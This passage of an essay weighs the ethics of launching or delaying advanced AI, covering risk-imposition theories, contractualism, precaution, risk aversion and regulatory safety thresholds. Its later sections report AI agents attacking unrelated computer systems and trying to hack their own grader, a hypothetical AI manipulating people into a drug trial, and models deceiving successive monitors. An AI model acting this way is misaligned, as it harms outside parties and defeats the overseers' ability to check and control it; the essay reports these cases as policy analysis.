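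He is clearly right about permission. Not knowing the odds is also a reason for care, though it makes the estimates hard to interpret. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. Häggström would require developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

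The size of the stakes is a weaker argument, because a bigger benefit can justify a bigger risk. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, saving five minutes might well be worth a 1% risk. Bostrom would say that we are all in that passenger's position, because ageing will kill us unless it is cured. His reply applies better to superintelligence than to GPT-5, which nobody expected to cure ageing.

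GPT-5 did not cause a catastrophe, but that doesn't settle whether releasing it was right, just as landing safely wouldn't justify what the driver did. Häggström recalls the first nuclear test in July 1945. Some of the physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, but their report still called further work "highly desirable". The people who went ahead with the test did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

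### If every risk violated a right

An obvious explanation of the passengers' refusal is that people have a right not to have others put them at risk. But almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the residents' chance of dying, so a right against all risk would forbid driving and make society impossible. If people instead have a right only against actual harm, a driver who jumps the bridge and lands safely has wronged nobody.

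Most people reject both conclusions. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, they think it unacceptable to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian but acceptable to drive with a 1 in a billion chance. A theory of risk has to explain why the lower probability makes driving acceptable.

The blogger Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this problem against deontologists who oppose AI. He argues that developing AGI is not certain to kill anyone but only raises the risk, as do driving to work and talking to someone who might catch your flu. Even playing outside could in principle start an epidemic that ends humanity. He thinks deontologists who accept these risks cannot reject AI merely for being risky, and that they become consequentialists once they start arguing about how big the risk is.

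He is right that nobody can consistently condemn AI just for carrying some risk. But a person can care about probabilities without adding up everyone's gains and losses. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would fix the leak but have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death each, or about ten deaths on average. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, but a manager might refuse because it is unfair to demand so much of one person. That decision is open to dispute, but it isn't hypocritical, because the manager has used the same numbers as a consequentialist and reached a different conclusion.

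### Which risks people may impose

The simplest solution is to say that people have a right only against risks above a certain probability. Hansson repeats Robert Nozick's objection that traditional theories of rights offer no principled way to set this threshold. On these theories, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Since they set no minimum for harm, it would be odd for them to set one for probability. A threshold might still be useful, as speed limits are, but it would not follow from the theory of rights.

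A risk threshold that makes sense for one driver may also be far too high for a company that endangers everyone. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström takes that figure very seriously but hesitates to base a moral prohibition on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm.

A risk threshold for each model also does not limit the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases. The total risk would be smaller if all the models shared the same possible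 flaw.

Hansson proposes a fair exchange of risks instead. He assumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, but he thinks this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair exchange that benefits the person exposed. Each risk need not benefit that person by itself. A stranger's driving is no use to you, but you benefit from a practice in which everyone may drive. People can also exchange different risks, as when you live near a factory whose product others use, and they live near one whose product you use. It isn't enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, because a factory may enrich a whole country while its neighbours breathe the pollution.

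Hansson asks whether the whole social system of risk-taking works to each person's advantage. He adds that the system must be equitable, because otherwise a society could leave all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

AI development currently does badly by Hansson's rule. Drivers endanger one another, but OpenAI's staff put a farmer in Kenya at risk without facing any comparable risk from the farmer. The farmer could gain from this arrangement only by sharing in the benefits of AI, and no company or government has guaranteed a share. Still, the rule does not in itself favour delay. If a treaty guaranteed everyone the resulting medicine, even a fairly dangerous launch might work to each person's advantage. A later, safer launch might be much better for them, though, and it is unclear under Hansson's rule which alternative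 the earlier launch should be compared with.

The remaining answer is that people may impose a risk on those who accept it. Hansson thinks that requiring everyone's actual consent would create a "society of stalemates", in which anyone could veto another person's car or coal fire. Häggström asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a statement from late 2025 that makes a similar demand. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, which calls for superintelligence to be prohibited until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

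Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, while Häggström guesses the opposite about ordinary people. Neither has asked them, and a developer who shares Decker's confidence has little reason not to ask.

### Justifying a gamble to each person

Contractualists try to keep what is attractive about consent without giving everyone a veto. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* explains the idea with Scanlon's example of Jones, a technician who is receiving painful electric shocks from equipment broadcasting the World Cup final. You can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes. You should do so however many millions are watching, because the viewers' objections cannot be added together and no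 single viewer has an objection as strong as his.

Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Ex post contractualists compare the burdens they expect people to end up with, even if nobody can yet say who will bear them. The philosopher Steuwer says the contrast is usually described as one between prospects and outcomes, though he finds that framing unhelpful.

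Suppose that 1,000 people each have 40 years left to live. An AI system would add ten years to their lives, but it would also cause accidents that killed ten of them, at random, soon after the launch. Each person would have a 99% chance of living another 50 years, which raises their average remaining life to 49.5 years. On the ex ante version, nobody can object to the launch, because everybody's prospects improve. On the ex post version, the launch is wrong, because the ten who would die have the strongest complaint. Each of them would lose 40 years, while each of the others would lose only the extra ten years if nobody launched the system.

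Mass vaccination is a good example in support of the ex ante view. A programme may protect nearly every child and still kill a few through rare side effects, yet it seems perverse to abolish it for the sake of victims who would have had good reason to want the vaccine. Ex post contractualists can answer that somebody will die, and that "the risk was only 1%" is a poor justification to give that person's family.

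The size of the benefit also matters. If the survivors would live for 1,400 years, refusing the system would deprive each of them of 1,360 years, far more than the 40 that each victim loses. An ex post contractualist who compared only years lost would then permit the launch, but one who gave priority to whoever ends up worst off would still forbid it.

### When everyone would die together

Now suppose that the system has a 1% chance of killing all 1,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. Each person's prospects are the same as before, so the ex ante version still permits the system. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives a reason to think that the ex post version would yield no objection to it.

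Curran describes a philanthropist who can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country, which saves 50 lives on average. If each citizen instead faced a separate risk, about 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it. An ex post contractualist could then fund the research for the sake of the 50 people it would save.

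But the catastrophe would kill everybody if it happened, and it almost certainly will not happen. Curran therefore discounts each citizen's complaint to nearly nothing, so the patients' complaints outweigh the citizens'. They also do so on the ex ante version, because the research hardly improves any citizen's prospects.

The same reasoning gives these results for the gamble with 1,000 people:

| | Ten people certainly die | 1% chance that all 1,000 die |
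|---|---|---|
| Average remaining life after a launch | 49.5 years | 49.5 years |
| Ex ante verdict | Launch | Launch |
| Strongest ex post complaint against launching | 40 years | 0.4 years |
| Strongest ex post complaint against refusing | 10 years | 9.9 years |
| Ex post verdict | Do not launch | Launch |

So the ex post version forbids a launch that is certain to kill ten people but permits a 1% gamble with extinction. Many readers will see this as a reason to doubt the theory. Curran replies that averages matter only as a guide to what we expect to happen, and so to what we can say in our defence. A philanthropist who lets the ten patients die cannot tell them that 50 other people would otherwise have died, because that was never a possible outcome.

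But Curran's example is about whom to help, and a company that launches a dangerous system imposes a risk on people, which contractualists can treat as a separate ground for complaint. The example also depends on the research making only a tiny difference. If a year's delay cut the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points, each person's claim would be 100,000 times as strong as a citizen's claim in Curran's example.

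### Compensation after extinction

Compensation can make ex post contractualism more permissive about ordinary risks. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when a piece of an aircraft falls on him. If ten million people live under flight paths and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury, about ten will be injured. A strict ex post contractualist would ground every plane for their sake. But if Jeb receives enough to make up for his injury, say $500,000, his complaint largely disappears and the flights can continue.

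The ex ante version does not easily justify paying Jeb after he is injured. Before the accident, a promise of $500,000 in the event of injury is worth 50 cents, so it would be just as good to give every resident 50 cents and owe Jeb nothing when the debris hits him, a result Endörfer calls callous.

Compensation works less well when the victim dies, and it is impossible after extinction, which would leave no relatives to receive the money, no company to pay it and no court to order the payment. A developer could in principle pay people in advance, but none could afford to. If a life is valued at $10 million, compensation for a 1% risk of death comes to $100,000 per person. Paying that to everyone on Earth would cost about $800 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

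The law professor Gabriel Weil would make developers pay for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. He explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts applying American negligence law consider whether a company took well-established precautions, but not whether building the system was reasonable at all. Similarly, they consider whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil would hold AI developers strictly liable, as the law already holds people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite, so developers would have to pay for the harm they caused even if they had been careful.

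Under Weil's proposal, courts would add punitive damages when an accident could easily have been a catastrophe, to cover the risk that no insurer could have covered. Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial, fails to recruit enough participants honestly and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, but the case would also be evidence that the developer had released a system capable of far worse deception.

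Such liability would pace AI launches flexibly, since a company would have little reason to delay a launch unless the expected damages rivalled the benefits. But the scheme depends on frequent near misses. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If that amount were $10 billion, the damages could cover a million deaths at $10 million each. Covering the death of everyone on Earth would require eight million near misses for every extinction.

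Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve systems in advance. Liability would still discourage much recklessness, but being liable for harm would not entitle a company to run the risk, just as a fine does not entitle a driver to speed.

### Whether delay puts people at risk

As Bostrom points out, nobody has a risk-free option, but the risks of disease and old age can exist without anyone imposing them. Hansson's right protects people from dangers that other people's actions create. A pause in AI development does not create these risks, but it does block a possible rescue from them, and blocking a rescue needs its own justification.

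If a pause does count as imposing a risk, a threshold would almost certainly forbid it, since some patients are very likely to die while it lasts. Hansson's rule is more flexible. A pause that offers those patients nothing is hard to describe as part of a system that works to their advantage, but one that came with faster trials and early access to new medicines would be easier to defend. Consent does not favour either side, since dying patients have not agreed to wait.

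In the earlier example with 1,000 people, launching at once carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 15%, but 20 people die in the meantime. If nobody knows who the 20 will be, waiting raises each person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to 83.3%, so ex ante contractualism favours delay.

The ex post version, as Curran applies it, favours launching at once. Twenty people will almost certainly die during the wait, and each of them loses an 80% chance of rescue. An immediate launch would raise the risk for each of the other 980 by only five percentage points.

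In reality, many people know that they are ill, so the ex ante version can favour haste too. For someone with a 60% chance of dying within the year, waiting lowers the chance of seeing a successful launch from 80% to 34%, while a healthy person's chance rises by only about five percentage points. Contractualists may hold that people have a stronger complaint against a company that endangers them than against a government that delays their rescue, but it would have to be about nine times as strong to justify waiting in this case.

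A more promising defence of delay allows weaker claims to add up if they are serious enough. Curran describes a test for this, based on the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's work. A claim can count against a stronger one only if its holder would be allowed to protect their own interest instead of saving the other person. You must cross a road to help a choking child, despite a tiny risk that a car will hit you. But few people think you must accept a one in twenty risk of death to save a stranger.

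The claims of the 980 therefore count together. On average, waiting saves 49 of them but leads to the deaths of 16 of the 20 whom an immediate launch would have rescued, so contractualists of this kind would wait. If the year's delay lowered the risk by only one in a million, each of the 980 would have no more at stake than someone crossing the road to reach the child, and these contractualists would launch at once.

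## Precaution and risk aversion

The arguments so far have mostly taken the probability of catastrophe as given. But informed people's estimates run from well under 1% to more than 90%, and some people doubt that any figure means much. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein (2024) repeats the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though it is doubtful that anyone would act on it. Sunstein sees no basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years.

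In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes between being cautious because the odds are unknown and being cautious because one cares more about bad outcomes than their odds alone would justify. Someone with the first reason might relax once scientists had measured the danger, while someone with the second would stay cautious.

### Weak and strong precaution

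The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions of the precautionary principle. At the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further, saying that people should take precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

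A legislator who accepts the weak Rio version of the precautionary principle cannot oppose safety tests for AI merely because nobody has proved that an AI could escape human control, but can still oppose them for costing too much. The strong Wingspread version creates a duty to act. Applied to AI, it would forbid a launch until the developer had shown that the system was safe.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. The paper accepts that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, and relies on the general view that it is above zero. Almost any powerful technology could meet that standard. A state could also fulfil a duty to regulate by requiring inspections, without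 delaying AI.

Sunstein's best-known objection is that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. If governments must prevent anything that might endanger health, they must stop AI because it might kill people, but they must also allow it because patients might die without it. Defenders reply that most versions of the principle apply only to grave dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This reply works well for a pesticide with a safe substitute, but less well for AI, where both sides can point to millions of potential deaths. Supporters of delay can answer that only launching AI threatens to kill everyone at once, but they then need a principle that applies specifically to catastrophes.

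### Choosing the least bad worst case

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), Sunstein proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He thinks regulators facing such risks may do well to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with two options. The first will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. The second looks wise if you know nothing about the odds, but you might prefer the first if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million. Gardiner therefore follows Rawls in limiting maximin to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little for gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and face an intolerable worst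 case if they choose otherwise. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

AI seems to meet maximin's requirement about probabilities, but people who cannot give an exact probability can often give a range, which is sometimes enough to decide. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting is right whenever the risk is above 18.6%. Knowing only that the risk is between 25% and 90% is therefore enough to conclude that people should wait, while a range of 1% to 15% supports the opposite conclusion. Maximin is needed only when the range includes the threshold. For AI it often does, especially since the rate of safety progress is as uncertain as the risk.

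AI fits the requirement about gains least well. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. It is hard to claim that a person with 40 years left who might gain 1,360 more cares little about them. However, how much people would give up depends on the proposal. A permanent ban gives up all the gains, while a two-year delay gives up very little for a healthy young person, and almost nothing on the impersonal view. Someone with a year to live may lose as much from the delay as from the ban. Rawls also assumed that the guaranteed minimum was acceptable, but this person's minimum is death within a year.

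Extinction is an intolerable outcome, but waiting has the same worst case, since humanity could die out from other causes in the meantime. If both options could end in extinction, maximin cannot rank one above the other. Choosing between them then requires comparing how likely each is to lead to extinction, even though maximin was supposed to work without probabilities.

To count as realistic, a threat needs scientific arguments behind it, though it need not be likely. AI researchers' warnings probably meet this condition, but past judgements of this kind give reason for caution. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for maximin, and Elster applied it to nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date.

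Another rule that needs no probabilities gives the opposite answer to maximin in Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching. Minimax regret tells people to minimise the most they could lose by having chosen wrongly:

| | If the launch would succeed | If the launch would fail | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 years | 0 years | 0 years | 40 years |
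| Never launch | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years | 1,360 years |

Under maximin, people should never launch superintelligence, because the worst outcome is 40 more years of life if they don't launch and none if they do. Minimax regret favors launching, because losing those 40 years would be a smaller mistake than missing 1,360 additional years. This second conclusion reverses if humanity would have a future without superintelligence and people count losing that future as worse than each losing another 1,320 years of life. Deciding without probabilities therefore still requires a judgment about values, and may make that judgment more important.

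In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive under special conditions. One reason is that a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything it had on preventing the first few. In his 2024 essay, he asks instead how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. He concludes that strong protection against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability is reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

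Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that appeals to precaution make hard choices look easy. Such appeals work when people know how to avoid a catastrophe and can do so with little sacrifice. In climate policy, they say, nobody knows in enough detail how to build a carbon-free energy system in time, and trying carries its own risks. A call to delay AI is similarly vague. A cap on training, a research ban and a treaty with inspectors have different worst cases, so anyone who invokes precaution still has to say which delay they mean.

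### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Buchak offers a middle way between expected value and maximin. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), she argues that rational people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is and still disagree about which gamble to take, because they differ in how much a small chance of something very good makes up for a large chance of something bad.

Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the good one, a cautious person might use p squared as the weight:

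value = worst outcome + p² × (best outcome − worst outcome).

An even chance of success then gets a weight of only 25%, and the bad outcome gets the other 75%. If the catastrophe probability is x, the chance of a good launch is 1 − x. Launching now is better than never launching when

(1 − x)² × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − √(40/1,400) ≈ 83%.

With ordinary expected value, the limit was 97%. If people would live only 60 years after a successful launch, it falls from 33% to 18%. Using higher powers of p represents greater caution:

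| How people weigh the chance of success | Highest acceptable risk if life expectancy becomes 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if it becomes 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| p (expected value) | 97% | 33% |
| p² | 83% | 18% |
| p³ | 69% | 13% |
| p¹⁰ | 30% | 4% |
| p², with diminishing value of extra years | 73% | 14% |

The last row adds Bostrom's adjustment for diminishing value. This is a separate kind of caution from Buchak's weights, because it concerns how much a long life is worth once you have it rather than what people should risk to get it.

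Someone who uses p¹⁰ values an even chance of success at less than a thousandth of certain success, which most people would call absurdly timid. Yet even this person would accept a 30% risk of death for 1,400 years of life. Anyone who finds a 30% limit far too high probably objects to something other than the size of the gamble, such as the lack of consent or the end of humanity.

Risk aversion also affects whether to launch much more than when. In the earlier world of 1,000 people, waiting a year raised each person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to 83.3%. Squaring both figures gives 64% and 69%, so waiting is still better. When living to see a successful launch is nearly all that matters, cautious and bold people prefer the same date, because both want the highest chance of it. They disagree more when the benefit is modest, because the ordinary years before a launch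 are then much of what they could lose.

A developer also has to decide whose attitude to risk should count. Buchak proposes that when we choose for other people without knowing their attitudes, we should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She adds that differences in attitude matter most in one-off gambles with very bad possible outcomes, because good and bad luck cannot average out. Launching superintelligence is an extreme example of such a gamble.

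The philosopher Richard Pettigrew finds her rule too strict. He points out that a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens think them too dangerous. He would give cautious people's preferences extra weight, but not a veto. In his example, the leader of eight climbers roped together must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend.

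Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, instead suggest that people think the leader should descend because they dislike exposing others to serious harm without their consent. This explanation fits other cases better. Few people object to a surgeon performing a promising but risky operation on a consenting patient, even if the surgeon does not know how cautious the patient is. If the explanation is right, the lack of consent from eight billion people matters more than uncertainty about their attitudes to risk.

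### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows that being more cautious can be a reason against preventing extinction if the future might be worse than no future at all. This is counterintuitive, because it seems natural that a more cautious person would try harder to prevent extinction.

He imagines that humanity could last a billion years in great happiness or in great misery, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. In his model, the happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million. Most of the remaining probability goes to a middling future. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good, but it is 100 times less likely, so preventing extinction is clearly worthwhile in expected value.

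A moderately cautious person might weigh chances by p to the power of 1.5. The tiny chance of the best outcome gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million, while the worst outcome gets about 15 in 100 million. Misery therefore counts almost five times as much as happiness, although it is far less likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more probable, so this person should regard it as harmful. Pettigrew finds that they should prefer a charity working towards a peaceful end for humanity over one trying to secure a happy future.

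He does not endorse that conclusion. He expects many readers to take it as proof that something is wrong with the model's impersonal, consequentialist view of value, but he leaves the question open. One could also blame the risk weights or the invented probabilities.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that even someone terrified of a miserable future has better options than hastening extinction. Such a person could work against permanent tyranny, war and cruelty, which reduces the chance of misery by making happiness, rather than extinction, more likely. Because hardly anyone would cooperate voluntarily, attempts to hasten extinction could also fail and leave survivors in a worse world.

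This reply is convincing about what to do, and it also changes what a cautious person should want from a delay in AI. Using the delay to prevent a dictator or a hostile AI from gaining permanent control is valuable whatever one's attitude to risk. A delay that only makes survival more likely is valuable if the survivors' lives would probably be good, which a very cautious impersonal consequentialist may not be willing to assume.

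### Keeping the choice open

A launch can still go ahead after a delay, but launching a system that people can't control may leave them no further choice. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information.

In the world of 1,000 people, suppose a system has a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw. A year of study might find the flaw, in which case the developers could repair it at once, but 20 people would die during the year. If c is the chance that the study finds a flaw that is there, waiting gives more expected survivors when

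(0.80 + 0.20c) × 980 > 800, or c > 8%.

The study is therefore worthwhile even if it would probably miss the flaw. Option value depends on learning something that could change the decision, so if the study had no chance of finding anything, the year's delay would lead to 20 deaths and bring no benefit.

*‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a September 2026 Financial Times column published in The Irish Times, argues that slowing AI is rational because its risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. People usually learn from disasters. The column gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects and led Britain to regulate medicines properly in the 1960s. An AI disaster of that size might lead to similar reforms, but a large enough one would leave nobody to enact them.

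Opponents of regulation can use option value too. Under official American guidance until 2023, agencies could defer a regulation while they gathered more data. A legislature that waits to regulate AI keeps the option of regulating later, but perhaps not for long if the technology spreads. The better test is which mistake would be easier to undo. Congress can repeal an unnecessary limit on training, although companies may have lost years of work by then, but it cannot recall a model that people all over the world have downloaded.

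Delay also has irreversible effects, since a pause is permanent for anyone who dies before it ends. For humanity as a whole, the main danger is that a delay becomes permanent abandonment. A pause that expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it keeps the choice more open than a ban that lasts until they repeal it, because supporters of the pause must win a vote to extend it, whereas opponents of the ban must win one to end it. However, the pause may expire before anyone has made the systems safe.

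### How safe is safe enough?

Regulators in other industries rarely rely on intuition to decide what is "safe enough". Aviation authorities started from the accident record for large aircraft, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million flight-hours. The authorities assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic faults, so they limited each one to no more than one occurrence per billion flight-hours.

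AI Futures Project's proposed limit is about 14,000 times looser than that last figure, as noted earlier, but that figure applies to each kind of fault separately. The proposed limit is about 140 times looser per hour than the target for all of an aircraft's systems together. That is still a large gap for an accident that could kill everyone instead of a few hundred passengers.

Nuclear regulators set limits by comparison with everyday dangers. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Since that risk was about 1 in 2,000 a year, the limit came to 1 in 2 million a year.

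To check a reactor against a limit, engineers break a possible disaster into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1975 American reactor study. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the main and backup cooling systems each fail one time in 100, all three happen together once in 10 million years, provided the failures are independent. If whatever disables the main cooling always disables the backup too, all three happen together once in 100,000 years.

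Jackson and colleagues explain why this is hard to do for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways its output conceals. The steps are also unlikely to be independent. A model that deceives one monitor may well deceive the next, so two 99% reliable monitors could provide little more protection than one. Twenty-two experts at a workshop that informed the paper did not agree on a method.

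Existing AI rules mostly avoid probabilities. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable. Companies have usually defined that point by what a model can do, such as giving meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. California's frontier AI law defines a catastrophe by its size, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It requires developers to assess the risk but sets no limit on how likely such a catastrophe may be.

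British safety regulators treat an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be about 1 in 800 billion a year for an accident that killed eight billion people. This shows how far the AI proposals are from ordinary industrial practice, although nobody designed the rule for extinction and no developer could demonstrate so low a probability.

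Published estimates of AI risk exceed even the limits for individuals. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts asked one group how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the 1 in 10,000 that British regulators treat as the highest risk an industry may impose on any member of the public. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade averages more than 1% a year, over 100 times that limit. AI Futures Project's proposed ceiling of about 11% a year for each company is over 1,000 times the limit.

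These estimates are much weaker evidence than an aircraft's accident record. The same survey asked another group only about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control advanced AI. This is just one of the ways AI could cause those outcomes, yet the group's median answer was 10%, twice as high. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, but this does not show how likely they thought it was.

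Developers should face a limit even when risk estimates are uncertain, because the true risk could as easily be higher than the estimate as lower. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend margins of safety like those engineers use when they build a bridge to carry more than its heaviest expected load. If estimates of AI risk could be ten times too low, a regulator who wanted to keep the true risk below 1% would have to stop any launch with an estimated risk above 0.1%.

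## How much safety a delay would buy

A regulator who blocks a launch because the estimated risk is too high also needs to know what would bring the estimate down. If another year of work would barely lower it, the regulator has to choose between accepting the risk and banning the system.

Nearly every tradition's verdict on delay depends on how much the delay would reduce risk. If it reduces none, a consequentialist finds extra deaths and no benefit, and a deontologist finds a government blocking a possible rescue without protecting anyone. On a justice view, older people lose years of life without younger people gaining any. Patience also isn't much of a virtue if waiting achieves nothing. The main exception is that someone who thinks humanity must consent to a launch could value a delay in which people debated and voted, even if the danger stayed the same. Amodei also wants more time for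 public deliberation, though his main argument is about risk.

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, a delay makes AI safer only through the work people do during it.

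### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei thought the six-month pause that campaigners asked for in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying those dangers in them to studying human psychology in bacteria. By September 2026 he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend).

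Two developments over the summer had persuaded Amodei to call for slower progress. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

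An Anthropic co-founder would spend the extra time on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), testing and running AI companies more carefully, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would check that companies did the work. He would then seek common limits on the pace of progress, first among companies in democracies and later worldwide.

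The bacteria comparison could justify waiting at any date, since researchers in 2029 may say that the models of 2026 were bacteria too. Bostrom assumes something similar when he predicts a burst of safety progress once the dangerous system exists. Amodei's best answer is that today's agents already cheat and hack, so researchers can study the failures that matter. But he doesn't estimate how much a delay would reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published by AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping with safety research.

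The disagreement between Amodei and Bostrom affects when to use a limited amount of delay. Suppose people can afford two years of it, and that the risk would be 50% without any. Let work on the finished system cut the remaining risk at the rates invented earlier (90% a year for six months, 50% for the next year, then 5%). The risk at launch is then:

| When the two years come | Work on earlier models removes 5% of the risk a year | Work on earlier models removes 50% a year |
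|---|---|---|
| Both before the system exists | 45% | 12.5% |
| One before, one after | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Both after | 7.7% | 7.7% |

If early work achieves little, people should save all the delay for the end, as Bostrom recommends. If today's models are as instructive as Amodei thinks, people should split the delay between early and late, because the late burst of progress soon fades. A late pause also requires somebody to hold back a finished and very valuable system. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will, the best plan in the right-hand column is to take both years early. That plan carries a risk of 12.5%, compared with about 15% for splitting the years and 29% for saving both for the end.

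### Safety research that AI can speed up

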